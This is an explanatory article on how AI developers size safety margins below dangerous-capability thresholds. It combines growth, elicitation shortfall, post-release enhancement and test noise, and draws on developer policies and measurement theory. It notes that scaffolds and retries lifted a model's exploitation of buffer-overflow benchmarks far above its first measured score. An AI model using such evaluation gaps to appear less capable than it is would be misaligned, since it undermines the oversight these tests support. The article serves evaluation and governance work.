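# Common units for adding and comparing AI capability safety allowances

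## The four allowances and how policies have stated them

A dangerous-capability assessment is a set of tests an AI developer runs to find out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by talking a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice at Google DeepMind. The developer picks tasks that stand in for a kind of misuse, and its own staff try to get the model to score as high as possible on them. If the score stays low, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards. That argument depends on fixing beforehand the level of a dangerous capability at which misuse becomes a real possibility. At this level, called the capability threshold, a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.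 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its scheme as having an if-then structure: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train stronger ones until certain safeguards are in place.

A score just below the threshold is weak grounds for going ahead. The test measures what one team could get one model to do at one time, but the decision has to hold for months, while the developer continues training and outsiders find new ways to use what it has already released. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, gives GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the paper also says it is hard to rule out that later modifications will make AI systems dangerous, so a developer who argues that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities must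 show a large margin of safety.

The margin is the total distance between a model's measured capability and the capability threshold. It is made up of allowances, each covering one named source of error or change. Four allowances matter here, and researchers usually measure each in a different unit. To judge whether a margin is wide enough, a developer must first convert them to one scale.

### The four allowances

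The growth allowance covers capability gained through further training or successor models before the next assessment. If a developer tests a model in January, starts using a successor internally in May, and tests again in July, the successor's capabilities go unmeasured from May to July. The usual unit is a rate over time. If scores on the relevant test rise by 12 points a year and the next test is six months away, the allowance is 6 points. Growth could also be measured against inputs such as computation and research effort. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not jump far as long as these inputs rise gradually, but they do not assume any limit on progress per calendar month, since AI may come to speed up AI research.

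The elicitation shortfall is the gap between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could have drawn out with methods available at the time. If testers ask each question once, and an attacker asks it twenty times and keeps the best answer, the attacker will get better results than the test report shows. The natural unit is a difference in test scores, which can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later project, Naptime, ran the same model in a new scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several.

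Elicitation has no natural stopping point. A tester can always write another prompt, build another tool or spend another week, and repeated failures do not show whether the model is near the limit of its capability. Shah and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary on how much elicitation to do, and note that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's staff. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* goes further and concludes that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability at all. Taken literally, that would make every finite allowance too small. Developers handle the problem by assuming an attacker with limited resources. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed to considering what a model could do with the scaffolding, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and expert prompting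 that a realistic attacker could obtain. This makes the shortfall estimable, but the allowance then depends on the developer's view of the attacker and changes when that view changes, even if the model stays the same.

Post-release enhancement is capability that a model gains after release from better tools, prompts, agent software, fine-tuning or more computation at run time. For example, an outside programmer might publish software that lets a model released six months earlier run code and check its own work. Researchers often express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. A gain of 5 means that the new software improved the model as much as five times the training compute would have.

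This allowance differs from the elicitation shortfall in whether the technique was available at the time of the first test. Naptime's scaffold was new, so its effect counts as enhancement relative to that test. Anyone could have let the model try several times from the beginning, so whatever retries alone would have added belongs to the shortfall. The published figures do not allow a clean split, because nobody reported the old scaffold with several attempts. A developer who enters the full 66-point rise, from 5% to 71%, under both allowances counts the same improvement twice.

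Measurement noise is the random error in a test result that comes from limited tasks and runs and from modeling choices. Statisticians express it as a standard error or an interval. If a model succeeds on 40% of 50 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. A threshold of 50% falls inside that interval, so the test cannot be used to distinguish a model that is safely below the threshold from one that has already crossed it.

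### Developers' rules from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind, stated its margin as a number. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger below the level it was worried about and aimed for a buffer of sixfold effective compute between the two. It wanted this buffer because developers train models in discrete sizes, serious tests take a long time, and a training run could overshoot the threshold during testing.

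If the threshold is 6 units of effective compute, the test triggers at 1. A model just under the trigger may grow fourfold, to 4, before the next test, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. In that worst case for growth, a new tool worth more than 1.5 times the training compute would have exhausted the buffer. Anthropic explained the excess of the buffer over the test interval as room for training to continue during evaluations, but it also relied on the buffer for other purposes. If staff discovered after release that they had under-elicited a model, the company expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing it unnecessary. The buffer was also supposed to help with errors from testing half-trained models. For higher levels of danger, Anthropic thought a more conservative buffer might be necessary to allow for the pace at which post-training methods improve. A single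 multiple of effective compute therefore covered growth, elicitation shortfall and some of the test error, without a breakdown.

Anthropic used two other units in the same document. It set an elicitation budget in money, counting a model as dangerous if post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost would make it so. It expressed its threshold for early signs of autonomous replication as a benchmark score, a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks.

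Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the fourfold interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. In the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that testing every three months had led teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over developing better methods. It also judged the science of evaluations too immature to predict the buffer's precise size with confidence, though it still regarded such predictions as a goal. It replaced the buffer with a requirement to match the likely efforts of adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would raise results on the same tests.

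Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment once a model had gained fourfold or more in effective compute on tests in risk-relevant domains, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic said it used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric that would estimate the effect of these improvements more precisely. It also said it left headroom in case someone fine-tuned a model through Anthropic's products, or stole it in the months after testing, and then pushed it over the threshold. It did not say how large the headroom was, and it called such future effects very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

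Version 2.2 also contained a checkpoint for autonomy, the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. With this checkpoint, Anthropic had used all four candidate units at one time or another: effective compute, benchmark score, task length and calendar time. Neither the 2023 text nor the 2025 text gives a rate for converting between these units. Anthropic said research was ongoing into an overall metric that would account for post-training improvements.

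Other companies mixed units as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers for SaferAI, an organization that grades such documents. It reports that the South Korean company NAVER tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. A sixfold rise in performance differs from a sixfold rise in compute, and a model that already scores above 17% on a percentage scale cannot improve sixfold, so the rule needs some other scale. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to assess progress in post-training enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling. Like Anthropic, it used elapsed time in place of a measure of enhancement.

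### Rules and grades since then

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Under version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy no longer includes the fourfold trigger, and it sets no numerical margin for how far below a threshold a model must be. The periods in months that remain only determine when reports are due.

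The thresholds themselves still contain numbers, mostly as rates of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July the company had changed this to a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation, and had a separate test of whether models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost. As an illustration, a footnote in version 3.4 converts the doubling from years of progress into effective compute. If a normal year brings three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double the rate then brings about 81-fold growth, which is two ninefold increases multiplied together.

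OpenAI also used time for its threshold on AI self-improvement. Stelling and colleagues quote it as a generational model improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", and the reviewers marked the company down for defining neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". Among the twelve developers, they found that only Anthropic set its test interval by both fixed time and change in compute.

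Vagueness about units has begun to matter in law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office frameworks that meet specified risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. An outsider can check whether a company kept to a six-month interval, but under Anthropic's current wording, Anthropic determines whether a model was significantly more capable than its predecessors.

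The same review graded each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On how post-training enhancements affect capability assessments, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each, which means partial implementation with important gaps. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or below. The top scores were much higher on two other subjects. For the frequency of testing, Anthropic received 100% and NAVER 90%, although seven developers again scored 10% or below. For the justification of elicitation methods, OpenAI received 90% and five companies received 0%.

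Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its design, so a precise interval could earn full marks even if it was far too long. They graded Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy, so its 100% for test frequency applies to the pairing of fourfold effective compute with six months, which the company has since dropped.

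## What must hold before allowances can be added

Converting every allowance to the same unit lets a developer add them up and compare the total with the distance to the capability threshold, but it does not guarantee that the total is meaningful.

### Ranks and distances

Psychologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone, could be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in 1940. One argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much a scale's numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

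He described four kinds of scale. On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale ranks things, as the hardness scale does for minerals, and any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

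A margin is a distance, so adding allowances requires at least an interval scale. Suppose a model scores 64 on a test and the threshold is 81, which leaves a margin of 17 points. On earlier, weaker models, a year's growth raised the score from 16 to 25 and better prompting raised it from 9 to 16. The allowances are therefore 9 and 7, and their total of 16 is less than the margin. Taking the square root of every score keeps the models in the same order, but the margin becomes 1 (from 8 to 9), each allowance also becomes 1, and the total is now twice the margin. If the scores only rank models, neither calculation is more correct than the other.

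In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) call a statement meaningful if its truth does not depend on which of the equally good scales is used. "Diamond is a hundred times harder than gold" is not meaningful in this sense, because it may be true on one hardness scale and false on another. "This margin is wide enough" is not meaningful either, for the same reason, when it depends on adding numbers that only show rank order.

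It is unclear which kind of scale AI capability has. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a capability score from item response theory as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. But *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about such scores. Some treat a doubling of the odds of success as a real quantity, while others argue that stretching the fitted abilities in any way that preserves their order gives an equally valid model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) still describes the same disagreement.

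Hours and arithmetic operations have true zeros and equal steps, which makes them look like safer units, but the capability they are used to measure may not have these properties. Pedersen and colleagues discuss memory experiments in which the share of words recalled is an exact figure, while the strength of the memory behind it may only allow ranking from weaker to stronger. Likewise, a developer can count the operations in a training run exactly without knowing whether each doubling adds the same amount of capability.

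Many statisticians reject the idea that scale types should dictate which calculations are allowed. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use Stevens's terms ignore the classical criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens conceded that averaging ranks, though improper, often gives fruitful results. The critics are partly right about safety margins, because whether a model has crossed the threshold depends only on order, so the answer is the same on every scale. The scale matters only because developers measure the influences separately and predict their combined effect by adding them. That prediction can be wrong, but developers can often check it.

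### Points, logits and multiples

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. If one model rises from 50% to 60% on a test and another rises from 85% to 93%, the first gains more in percentage points, 10 against 8. But the second gains more in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, with 0.85 against 0.41. The first model's odds rise from 1 to 1.5, while the second's rise from about 5.7 to 13.3. The second model also cuts its failure rate by more than half, from 15% to 7%.

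Neither unit is right for every purpose. If an attacker uses a model against a hundred separate targets, the first rise brings ten more successes and the second brings eight, so percentage points describe the harm well. If an attack requires ten independent steps in a row, each with the test's success rate, the first rise increases the chance of completing it from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the second increases it from 20% to 48%. In this case, the rise that is larger in logits also adds more danger, although logits don't measure the danger exactly either.

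Logarithms also help with influences that multiply, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Radio engineers use this when they calculate a link budget in decibels. A hundredfold amplification counts as +20 and a thousandfold loss as −30, and the total of −10 means that a tenth of the power arrives. In natural logarithms, Anthropic's original sixfold buffer splits into fourfold growth and the remaining factor of 1.5 as 1.39 + 0.41 ≈ 1.79 (the terms are rounded). Someone who subtracted the multiples directly would get 6 − 4 = 2 and conclude that a tool equivalent to doubling the training compute still fits, but that tool and fourfold growth would together reach eightfold and overshoot the threshold.

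Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, because on other scales ratios depend on where zero is set. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit the same warming, from 50 to 68, looks like a 36% rise. If a capability index has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, a developer can subtract one score from another but cannot say that a model has become 10% more capable.

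### When two effects add

Anyone can check that weights add by pressing two lumps of clay together and weighing the result. Abilities can't be physically combined like this, which for a time persuaded many researchers that psychological measurement could never produce more than rankings. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published additive conjoint measurement, a method that doesn't require physical combination. They worked out when two influences on an outcome can be measured on scales where their effects add, even if the outcomes themselves can only be ranked.

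Applying the idea to AI models requires a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each set of tools. The effects of model and tools add if a single order-preserving rule can convert every score into the sum of a fixed number for its model and a fixed number for its set of tools.

Two checks can show that a table of model performance with different sets of tools is not additive in any unit, without trying every possible unit. First, the sets of tools must rank in the same order for every model, and the models must rank in the same order for every set of tools. The second check, double cancellation, uses three models and three sets of tools. If model A with tools Y outperforms model B with tools X, and model B with tools Z outperforms model C with tools Y, then model A with tools Z must outperform model C with tools X. If performance were a sum of model and tool contributions,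 adding the first two comparisons would put B and Y on both sides, where they cancel. Failing either check rules out additivity, but passing both does not prove it.

*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) connected this theory with a standard model of test results. In the Rasch model, the logit of a person's chance of answering a question correctly equals the person's ability plus the question's easiness. If AI tests behaved like this, a tool might add 0.5 logits to every model's ability. It would then raise a 50% success rate to 62%, but a 95% rate only to 97%. An analyst working in percentage points would conclude that the tool does little for strong models, even though its effect in logits is the same for every model.

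Whether the data fit the Rasch model must be tested separately. Perline and colleagues applied the model to records of 490 released convicts, using nine yes-or-no facts about each, such as prior convictions and employment, to estimate how likely someone was to complete parole. The data passed an overall test of fit, but six of the nine items failed a more specific test of whether each item stayed equally "easy" for people with low and high totals. A good overall fit can therefore hide changes in the size of an effect along the scale, which are the main worry for a safety margin.

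### The missing cross term

Two influences interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose that today's model scores 40 on a dangerous-capability test and its successor will score 52, so growth is 12. A new agent program lifts today's model to 48, so the enhancement is 8. If the program helps stronger models more, the successor might reach 66 with it. The total rise is then 26:

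total = growth + enhancement + cross term = 12 + 8 + 6

The cross term is the score with both changes, minus the score with growth alone, minus the score with the enhancement alone, plus the starting score: 66 − 52 − 48 + 40 = 6. A developer who only added the separate allowances for growth and the enhancement would leave 20 points, which is 6 too few. A table of separate allowances omits the cross term because each entry comes from changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

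The sum would be correct if the developer measured the enhancement on the successor, where it is worth 14. Steps always add up when each starts where the previous one ended. But the successor usually does not exist yet when the developer sets the margin, so the developer has to either estimate the cross term from past generations or leave room for it by judgment.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much computation LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, need to reach a given prediction error. At an error threshold of 3.4, after subtracting the part that no model can remove, the LSTM is 7.9 times less efficient, and at the stricter threshold of 2.5 it is 29 times less efficient. An allowance based on the easier target would be too small by a factor of about 3.7 at the harder one, and taking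 logarithms would not fix this. By contrast, the choice between two common training procedures, Adam and SGD, seems to matter equally at every scale. A fixed multiple may therefore suit some improvements but not others. These are improvements in training, so the results don't directly estimate the effect of tools that users add after release.

Some interactions disappear when the unit of measurement changes. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The speed increase is the same, but its effect on travel time depends on the starting speed.

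Psychologists often cannot tell which unit to trust, because they want to measure an ability but can see only a test score. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the share of correct answers fell faster in one condition than in the other. He drew four curves that might link the share of correct answers to the quality of the stored memory. The difference in forgetting remained under two of the curves, vanished under another, and reversed under the last.

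Changing the unit cannot remove every interaction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a genetic factor that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. The AI equivalent would be agent software whose long instructions help a strong model but confuse a weak one. No unit can turn that effect into a fixed allowance. Even a removable interaction may cause trouble because all the allowances must share one unit, and a unit that makes the allowances for growth and tools additive could make those for fine-tuning or repeated attempts non-additive.

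### Shifts and random errors

Even on a scale where effects add, some allowances can't simply be added. Growth, elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement are mostly shifts, which move the dangerous level of capability closer. Expected shifts can be added whether or not they are related. If a developer expects growth of 12 points and a shortfall of 8, the expected total is 20.

Random errors go in both directions and partly cancel. When they are independent, the standard error of a sum is the square root of the summed squares of the separate standard errors. If the growth estimate has a standard error of 4 points and the shortfall estimate one of 3, the total has √(16 + 9) = 5, not 7. The largest error has the most effect on the total. If a test has a standard error of 7 points and another source adds one of 4, the total is about 8.1, and halving the smaller error only lowers it to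 about 7.3. The developer would reduce the total far more by adding tasks to the noisy test.

If two errors a and b have correlation r, their combined standard error is √(a² + b² + 2rab). Errors of 4 and 3 combine to about 6.1 when r is 0.5, and to their sum, 7, when r is 1. Correlation is quite likely in practice. If the growth and shortfall estimates come from the same flawed benchmark, its flaws can push both the same way. A developer who pads each allowance for its own uncertainty and then adds the padded figures has in effect assumed a correlation of 1. This is cautious, and may be sensible when nobody knows the correlation, but it makes the margin wider than independent errors would require.

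The elicitation shortfall should be added directly, because weak prompting makes a model look less capable in run after run. Repeating the test would reduce the noise but not the shortfall. A shortfall of 8 and growth of 12 therefore add up to 20. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give 14.4, as though the two might cancel. Only the uncertainty about the shortfall's size belongs under the square root with the random errors.

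The unit also affects the noise. On 50 independent tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points at a 50% success rate and 3.6 at 93%. In logits, it is about 0.28 and 0.55 respectively, because the logit scale stretches differences near 100%, which enlarges both progress and uncertainty there.

### Five questions for every unit

1. Are equal steps equal in meaning? A rise from 20 to 30 should represent the same change as a rise from 70 to 80, or at least predict the same consequences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) asks a similar question of safety tests: whether differences in score allow interpretable comparisons across models, benchmarks or time.

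2. Can a developer measure all four allowances in it? Months suit growth, for example, but a test with too few tasks produces an error in points. To state that error in months the developer needs a conversion rate, which has an error of its own.

3. Does an allowance keep its size as models improve? Developers measure a tool's effect on the models they have and apply it to models they do not have yet. Measurements on several generations can show whether the effect is stable, and one measurement cannot.

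4. Does the unit still work at the frontier? Perline and colleagues had to leave out the eight convicts with perfect totals, because the Rasch model cannot estimate an ability for someone who never fails. A model that solves every task on a test poses the same problem, since its logit is infinite and its true distance from other models is unknown.

5. Does it track the harm of concern? Pedersen and colleagues imagine a survey that asks how many Beach Boys records people have bought. The answers would correlate with age, and so would predict arthritis and heart disease without measuring anyone's health. A general capability score could likewise rise in step with a model's skill at designing weapons for years, and then stop doing so when a developer trains the model for something else.

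## Multiples of effective training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two developers who spend the same number can still end up with models of very different quality, because one of them has a better network design, cleaner data or better training settings. Effective compute allows for this by multiplying the physical count by an efficiency factor:

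effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical training compute

If a new training recipe needs a third as many operations as an older one to get the same result, its efficiency relative to the older recipe is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new recipe counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Epoch AI's explainer *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows this on a graph of capability against compute. Better software shifts the curve left by some factor, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher one with the same compute.

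Nobody observes the efficiency factor directly, so researchers usually estimate it from the rise in capability that extra physical compute doesn't explain, which they attribute to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain.

Estimates of this remainder vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that nearly agree: a halving of the compute needed for a given performance about every 8 months (a factor of 2.8 a year), a guess of about 4 a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a factor of about 3 from a study of prices. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of a capability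 index and arrives at a factor of 60 a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, the growth allowance for six months is about 3.5-fold with threefold annual efficiency growth and about 15-fold with sixtyfold growth. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the smallest training run needed to reach a given level may shrink faster than the frontier advances. A developer who states a growth allowance in this unit still has to choose a rate of efficiency growth.

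### The compute-equivalent gain

The efficiency factor covers improvements in training. To bring in tools, prompts and other changes to a finished model, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare enhancements that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, where ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Their method has four steps:

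1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases comes from Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who worked with GPT-3 models on mathematical word problems. The enhancement was a verifier, a copy of the model that judges whether a proposed solution is correct. The researchers had the original model attempt 7,500 training problems 100 times each, and trained the verifier on the results. In the test, the model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies simply to give correct answers.

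With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about 26. (Exactly 6 billion would give 29, but they list the GPT-3 model of that class at 6.7 billion.) Since even the larger model fell short of the enhanced score, C′ must be more than 26 times C. Most of their other figures are also lower bounds. Training the verifier used about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

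### The attraction of a common currency

Davidson and colleagues call the gain a "common currency" and used it to survey enhancements. Most of those they could measure raised benchmark scores as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and many matched a factor of more than 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A developer's safety team can compare these figures directly with its margin. For example, if an enhancement improves dangerous capabilities as much as benchmark scores, fourfold growth and one fivefold enhancement together make a factor of 20, which Anthropic's original sixfold buffer would not have covered.

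The unit also suits growth, because a developer chooses the size of a training run before it begins and an auditor can check that size afterwards. Developers describe their research in the same terms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. Their base-10 logarithms are 0.08, 0.30 and 1.00. If the three multipliers don't interfere with one another, their combined gain is 1.38 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 24-fold.

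### One enhancement, many gains

The size of a gain in effective training compute depends heavily on the test, which makes it less of a common unit than it looks. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers that were cleaned in a way that preserved their mathematical notation. On MATH, a hard mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain was more than 67-fold. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM, so the gain was less than 9-fold.

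For their point estimates, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase in compute. This gave multiples of about 1,700 on MATH and 5 on both GSM8k and a set of science and engineering questions. When Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the multiple for MATH rose to 1.2 million. They consider some of these results implausibly high and suspect this assumption is the cause. They also used the 8-billion model as the baseline for MATH and the 62-billion model for GSM8k, so some of the difference between the two benchmarks' multiples may be due to model size.

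The straight-line method turns small errors into large ones, because the number of points per tenfold compute sits in an exponent:

gain = 10^(rise in score ÷ points per tenfold compute)

LATS, an agent program that searches through many sequences of actions, scored 39 points higher than an earlier program on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Davidson and colleagues estimated from only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that ten times as much training compute adds 15 points on this test, so the LATS gain is equivalent to about 400 times as much training compute. That multiple would be about 1,800 if ten times the compute added 12 points, and about 150 if it added 18.

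The estimate also depends on which models are compared. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, raised PaLM's scores on several tests about as much as multiplying its training compute by 9. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a later family of models, they got a multiple between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. They attribute the difference to the later tests being mostly less mathematical and to Google having trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. The largest PaLM's extra compute therefore improved its scores less than it should have, which made the prompting look better by comparison.

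The measure fails on the eighth test, a set of algebra questions called Aqua, where the larger of the two later models scored worse than the smaller one. As a result, the formula gave chain-of-thought prompting a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, even though the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. On a test where extra compute barely helps, the formula instead overstates gains, so a modest improvement counts as an enormous multiple.

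The multiple also has no sensible value when a bare model can't do the task at all. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for agent programs that let a model play Minecraft or run chemistry equipment. This is a serious gap for safety work, since breaking into a computer network also requires software that runs commands, and a model that can only write text would fail at any size. Their paper suggests comparing one agent program with another, which would show how much the newer program adds but leave the value of the older one unknown.

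### Combined gains and two definitions

Adding the logarithms of separate gains gives the combined gain only if the gains multiply exactly. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several enhancements serve the same task, making the combined gain much lower than the product, but they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has since reported such a measurement for improvements in training. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an older network design, but the measured improvement from the combination was 7.9-fold.

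Some evidence supports multiplying the gains from separate enhancements. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos estimated that on HotpotQA, LATS alone was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 400, and ReAct alone, a method that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, by about 4. Multiplying these gives 1,600, and their estimate for the combination was about 1,850. The match surprised them, but it is weak evidence because all these numbers depend on the same two-model estimate of how scores rise with compute.

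Where enhancements overlap, adding their logarithms makes the allowance too large, which is the safer mistake. Ignoring the interaction between growth and enhancement is more worrying because it could make the allowance too small. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from enhancements.

The definition is also ambiguous when a gain changes with model size. Suppose an unaided model gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, a model with a new tool gains 15, and both score zero at the same small amount of compute. After four tenfold increases, the unaided model scores 40 and the model with the tool scores 60. The unaided model would need two more tenfold increases to reach 60, so by this definition the tool is equivalent to 100 times more compute. But the model with the tool would reach 40 after only two and two-thirds tenfold increases, so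 by a second definition the tool reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition and call the second equally valid.

The first is the better choice for a safety margin, because the developer wants to know how large an unaided model would have to be to match the enhanced one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain as a function of compute, so the 100 and the 22 are values of the same function at two points. This removes the ambiguity, but the developer then needs the whole function instead of a single number.

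### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Scale dependence also affects the efficiency factor in the formula for effective compute. Multiplying efficiency by physical compute assumes that a better algorithm increases effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) considered whether new algorithms change how steeply performance improves with scale, and judged the effect negligible because its statistical fits put the yearly change in slope close to zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also treats progress as a constant shift in its main estimates, but acknowledges that the slope might change instead. If it does, the gain from better algorithms at a given budget could grow substantially as budgets increase.

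*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes the constant shift. In its training runs, transformers pulled further ahead of the older LSTM networks as performance targets became stricter. The paper then extrapolates to 2023 computing budgets and estimates that algorithmic progress since 2012 amounts to a factor of about 3,360 at that scale. Most of this comes from two changes whose value grows with scale: the switch to transformers (352-fold) and a better balance between model size and amount of data (3.7-fold). In a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

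The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budgets are about a million times the 10¹⁶ FLOP at which the fitted curves begin. The exact multiples are sensitive to the fitted slope for LSTMs, and the comparison leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the case against the simple product as conclusive. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough training compute to exploit them.

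A developer who tests a new training method on small models may therefore underestimate its effect in the next large run. The measured gain in effective compute also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one fixed modern design appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, because its advantage over them widens as the runs grow. The same series shows no efficiency gain when measured against ordinary transformers, since its roughly twofold advantage over them stays constant.

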